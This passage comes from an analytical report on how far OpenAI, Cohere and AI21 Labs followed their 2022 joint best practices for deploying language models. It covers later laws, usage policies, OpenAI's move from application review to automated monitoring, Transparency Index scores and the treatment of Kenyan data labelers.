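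These duties write into law parts of the first and fourth practices, on usage guidelines and documentation, with fines for providers that do not comply. But the Act does not require a provider to make its usage policy public, and it lets the provider decide most of what the policy forbids. Many open-weight models under free licences are exempt from these documentation duties unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, so it covers OpenAI and Cohere. It also applied to AI21 Labs' language models if the company sold them there.

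California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. Developers must also publish each new frontier model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. This requirement again resembles the joint statement's advice on usage guidelines, but the law mainly addresses much larger dangers, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

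New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration for covered developers. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), companies with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. California uses the same revenue threshold for its main duties. OpenAI's revenue is far above the threshold, while Cohere and AI21 Labs are much smaller and probably fall below it.

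Neither the EU nor the two states cite the joint statement in their laws. The similarities are weak evidence of influence, because OpenAI already followed most of the practices before June 2022, and Google already published model cards, as VentureBeat pointed out at the time. Lawmakers could have learned about usage guidelines and documentation from these earlier examples. The defence of the joint statement as a first text is only partly convincing, because voluntary practices did become legal duties, but there is no public evidence that the statement helped bring this about. The statement's advice on data labelers and diverse teams has no equivalent in the duties these laws place on model developers.

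### A legal risk for joint action

Companies that agree on standards among themselves may break competition law, whereas governments impose duties on each company separately. Participants in a workshop that Schuett and colleagues held in May 2023 named antitrust concerns as one obstacle to spreading best practices. According to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, chatbot subscribers sued those four companies on 18 September 2026, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

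## Did the three companies do what they had recommended?

There is much more public evidence about OpenAI's conduct than about that of Cohere or AI21 Labs. Most of the evidence for all three concerns what they publish, which is only a rough guide to what they do. A company can test a model carefully without publishing the results, or publish a strict policy and ignore it. A company may also have followed a practice for reasons other than the joint statement. OpenAI, for example, had adopted most of the practices before it recommended them.

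### Usage guidelines

All three companies published rules of use. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) compared their policies with those of 27 other developers, as they stood in April 2024. He looked for binding restrictions in each developer's terms of service, then in the licence of its main model, and then in any separate document that either made binding. He found 127 distinct prohibited uses across the 30 policies, counting two prohibitions as the same only if their wording was nearly identical.

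OpenAI and Cohere each prohibited 46 uses. Among the 18 developers that did not release their main model's weights, only Anthropic prohibited more (69), and the average was 20. AI21 Labs banned misinformation outright. It also barred customers from automatically posting generated text on any public site where more than 100 people might see it, and Cohere also had a rule against automated posting. Such rules are well suited to preventing spam and astroturfing, two harms named in the joint statement, because both depend on posting in bulk.

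A policy with more prohibitions is not necessarily stricter. As Klyman points out, all 30 policies prohibit illegal content, and a broad ban like this can cover more than a dozen narrow ones. Companies can also loosen their rules, as OpenAI reportedly did in January 2024 when it deleted a line prohibiting "military and warfare" uses.

Klyman quoted the joint statement as a sign that norms on use restrictions had begun to emerge. But it is hard to credit the statement with the policies themselves, because OpenAI had detailed rules by 2021 and 27 of the developers in the study had never signed the statement. Klyman concluded that developers adopt these policies to reduce legal and reputational risks, and more than 40 of the 127 prohibited uses involve potentially illegal content.

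A company can also easily publish rules that it does not enforce, and Klyman found that developers rarely explained how they enforced theirs. Of 14 developers that submitted reports to Stanford-led researchers in 2024, ten gave some general details about enforcement. Eight disclosed whether users could appeal, and seven disclosed whether they gave reasons when they acted against someone.

### The end of OpenAI's pre-launch review

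Before the end of 2022, OpenAI stopped requiring application approval, one of the four enforcement tools in the joint statement. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, published on 1 March 2023, lists the removal among several changes that followed six months of feedback from API customers. Its only explanation, given in parentheses, is that the change was "unlocked by improving our automated monitoring". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the change the same day in a tweet reproduced by Gizmodo (2023), along with new terms and policies that he called "more developer-friendly".

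There is a good case for calling this a substitution, because the companies had let providers choose among the four tools, and monitoring was one of them. Monitoring also makes up for the main weakness of a review, since it can show what customers do with the model after launch. Once OpenAI had ended its waitlist, new customers could sign up within minutes, and a team that checked every product by hand would have had to grow as they did so.

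But a review can stop a harmful product before anyone uses it, whereas monitoring finds misuse after it has begun. A reviewer can also consider whether a model should be used for a given purpose at all, which may not be possible to judge from traffic records. OpenAI published no figures with the announcement on how many applications its reviewers had rejected, or how many of those its monitoring would have caught. Customers' wishes evidently influenced the decision too.

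Two other changes in the same announcement made monitoring more important and possibly harder. OpenAI priced its new model at $2 per million tokens, a tenth of the price of its existing GPT-3.5 models. At that price, the 10,000 fake reviews in the earlier example would cost about $1.60, plus a charge for the instructions, instead of just under $50. OpenAI also began deleting API data after 30 days by default, with stricter options for some customers. This protects customers' privacy but may leave investigators with little evidence if someone misuses a model slowly over several months.

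On balance, OpenAI replaced one recommended tool with another and gave up its only check on a product before launch. Whether this left users less protected depends on how well the monitoring worked, and OpenAI now discloses less about that. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenAI's disclosures about enforcement in two successive years. In 2024, OpenAI cited a document on GPT-4 that described human reviewers, automated classifiers, investigations of unusual traffic, and penalties ranging from a warning to a ban. The equivalent 2025 document for o3 included little more than a remark that the model can refuse to generate an image if a request may violate OpenAI's policies. OpenAI may well have been enforcing its rules as before, but outsiders had less information to check this.

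There is little public evidence of how the other two companies enforced their policies. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scored each company on what it disclosed about its usage policy, including enforcement. Sixteen months after the joint statement, OpenAI earned 80% of the available points, Cohere 40% and AI21 Labs 20%. By 2025, on a revised set of questions, AI21 Labs had risen to 80% and OpenAI had fallen to 60%.

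AI21 Labs had also changed how it released its models. It signed the joint statement in 2022 as an API provider, but its main model in the 2025 study, Jamba 1.6, had open weights. Most of the statement's advice on enforcement did not apply to copies that people ran themselves.

### Reports on misuse

Of the three companies, only OpenAI has a substantial public record of disclosing what it learns about misuse. It publishes case studies of operations it has disrupted, including the 2026 report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, and now gives some regular statistics. According to its *Trust & transparency* page, OpenAI sent 126,597 child safety reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children between January and June 2026. The page also lists the government requests for user data in the same period, with 146 for content, 620 for other information and 28 in emergencies.

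This is a clear advance on the single vague figure that OpenAI gave in March 2022. A count of reports is evidence that OpenAI is looking for abuse, but it doesn't show what share of the abuse OpenAI finds. Totals also leave out the most useful lessons for another provider, such as which safeguards failed and why.

OpenAI would now have to publish some of this information even if it had never signed the joint statement. In the cover letter to its 2025 report under the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online services, OpenAI cites two articles that require providers to publish regular reports on content moderation. The case studies are a better example of the voluntary sharing the companies had in mind, although OpenAI began publishing lessons about misuse three months before the statement.

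### Testing, documentation and the Transparency Index

The best measure of change over time is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which Stanford-led researchers score AI developers on how much they disclose, using 100 questions worth one point each. Percy Liang, who welcomed the joint statement in 2022, co-wrote the index.

OpenAI scored 48 in 2023, 49 in 2024 and 35 in 2025. AI21 Labs rose from 25 to 75 and then fell to 66. Cohere was close to the average of 37 in 2023 and has not had a score since. Among the six companies that appear in all three editions, OpenAI dropped from second place to fifth and AI21 Labs climbed from fifth to first.

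The researchers changed their method twice, so the totals are not directly comparable. In 2023 they searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and companies could earn points by publishing something for the first time. About half of AI21 Labs' points came from information it had not previously disclosed. Before the researchers asked, a reader could have learned little about the company's practices, even though it had been recommending documentation for more than a year. The improvement is probably due more to the Index than to the joint statement.

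For 2025, Wan and colleagues kept only nine questions unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and adapted the rest from old ones. They also raised the standard for earning a point. For example, a company could once earn a point for loosely describing what its model can do, but now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. Both companies' scores therefore fell partly because the test was harder.

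AI21 Labs and OpenAI did disclose less in some areas. In 2024, AI21 Labs had disclosed how much text and computing power it used to train its model, but it did not do so for the next one. OpenAI had previously named Microsoft as the supplier of its computing power, but stopped naming its supplier. The scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into responding to the researchers. AI21 Labs gained 19 points in 2025, more than any other company, by responding to their first assessment.

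The total score is a poor test of the joint statement in any case, because much of the Index covers subjects that the three companies never mentioned in 2022, such as energy use and the cost of training. The results for 2025 look quite different when broken down by subject:

| Subject | AI21 Labs | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | 60% | 60% |
| Measures to reduce the model's risks | 60% | 80% |
| Monitoring after release | 71% | 71% |
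| Safeguards and advice for customers | 100% | 100% |
| Usage policy | 80% | 60% |
| How the company acquired training data | 92% | 8% |
| Computing power | 22% | 0% |
| Basic information about the model | 75% | 0% |

The first five rows are closest to the 2022 practices, and the two companies score nearly the same on them. OpenAI's low total comes mainly from its secrecy about how it builds its models. OpenAI and AI21 Labs were two of only four companies, out of 13, that tested their models for risks before release and published the results at the time. Both also named outside organisations they had hired to assess risks. OpenAI, but not AI21 Labs, was one of three companies that published evidence on how well their safety measures worked. Neither released the code and prompts that others would need to repeat its risk tests.

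OpenAI and AI21 Labs broadly followed their own recommendations on evaluation and documentation, at least for the models in the 2025 study. OpenAI was already doing so before the joint statement.

Cohere's record is much harder to judge because it was one of seven companies that declined to take part in 2025. The researchers wrote their own reports on six companies that had not submitted one, but not on Cohere. One company that declined, which the researchers did not name, said that this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a business that sells to other businesses. That is a weak argument, because the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses.

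Cohere's later promises to the White House do not fill the gap. A 2025 study of how well companies had kept those promises, cited by Wan and colleagues, found the least evidence on the promise to protect model weights from theft. By the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies that had signed had published nothing on the subject. By late 2025, eight of the 13 companies in the Index had published something about it, some of them because the researchers had asked, but Cohere was not among the 13.

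There is even less evidence on whether the companies followed the advice to build diverse teams and seek broad input. AI21 Labs disclosed how it organises the staff who develop its main model, but this does not show their backgrounds. Klyman wrote that developers draw up their usage policies without involving users or outside partners, though he noted that some had begun to experiment with surveys.

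### The people who label data

The most serious criticism of any of the three companies concerns the recommendation to treat workers with respect. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME investigation, described how OpenAI obtained labeled examples of toxic text for a filter that it later built into ChatGPT. Perrigo reviewed hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviewed four of the workers, who spoke anonymously.

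From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, an outsourcing firm with an office in Nairobi. Some described child sexual abuse, torture and suicide in graphic detail. About three dozen people worked in three teams, which dealt with sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. They took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of work.

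Three of the four workers said Sama expected them to label between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. All four said the work had left them mentally scarred, and that counselling sessions were rare and unhelpful because of the pressure to be productive. One described recurring visions of a scene he had read.

Sama disputed much of this. It put the workload at 70 passages per shift and pay at $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax, but would not say which jobs earned the higher amounts. It said that its hourly fee also covered infrastructure, benefits and supervisors, and that workers could see licensed therapists individually or in groups at any time. OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. It said its "previous understanding" was that Sama offered individual counselling, limited exposure to explicit content and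 let workers refuse any task without penalty.

OpenAI's project with Sama ended about three months before OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs published their joint advice on labor, so OpenAI did not break a standard it had already recommended. Sama decided to end the work in February 2022, eight months early, and delivered its last batch in March. It told Perrigo that it withdrew after OpenAI asked for images in illegal categories as part of a separate pilot project. OpenAI said there had been a miscommunication and that it had never wanted such material. Sama employees said their managers had also blamed an earlier TIME article about the firm's work for Facebook.

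OpenAI already knew about the problem when it helped write that advice. In a footnote to its account of misuse, published on 3 March 2022, OpenAI called labeling toxic data "a critical component" of its work and described protecting labelers' mental health as an industry-wide challenge. It did not mention that its own supplier, Sama, was withdrawing at about that time. The companies later gave only one example of a standard for outside firms, a right to opt out of tasks. OpenAI believed Sama had offered that right all along.

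The Kenyan case therefore suggests two weaknesses in the recommendation. A provider may think its supplier meets a standard without having checked, and the companies did not recommend any checks. Refusing a task can also cost workers money. The most junior workers earned a basic salary of about $170 a month, plus a bonus of about $70 because the material was explicit. When the project ended, most of the team moved to other work and lost the bonus, and some lost their jobs. One worker recalled that when managers said they wanted to protect staff from such content, the staff answered that the work was how they provided for their families.

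OpenAI discloses so little that it is unclear whether data workers' conditions have improved. In the 2023 Index, it earned 14% of the points for information on data labor, while Cohere and AI21 Labs earned none. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of the 2025 edition, gives the company no points for describing data workers' instructions, pay, location or protections.

AI21 Labs has since become more open. In Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report*, the company says that its new human-written data comes only from its own staff in Israel, who earn between $60,000 and $150,000 a year. They rate the model's answers for bias, toxicity and accuracy, and rewrite the poor ones. The company names no specific protections for people who read harmful text. If its account is accurate, these workers were in a much better position than those in Nairobi. That may be more because the company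 chose to employ its own annotators than because of the 2022 best practices.

### The promise to update the principles

There is no sign that the three companies have kept their promise to revise the recommendations. In August 2026, OpenAI's page still had the text of 2 June 2022, with no note of a revision and no link to a later version. OpenAI does note changes elsewhere. Its March 2023 announcement about the API, for example, has a note dated 2024 saying that a product had changed its name.

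By then OpenAI had plenty to update. The page still suggests application approval as a way to enforce usage guidelines, more than three years after OpenAI announced that it had replaced this with better monitoring. If the monitoring worked as well as OpenAI said, explaining how it replaced the reviews could have helped other providers. The advice on labelers also hasn't changed since the TIME investigation.
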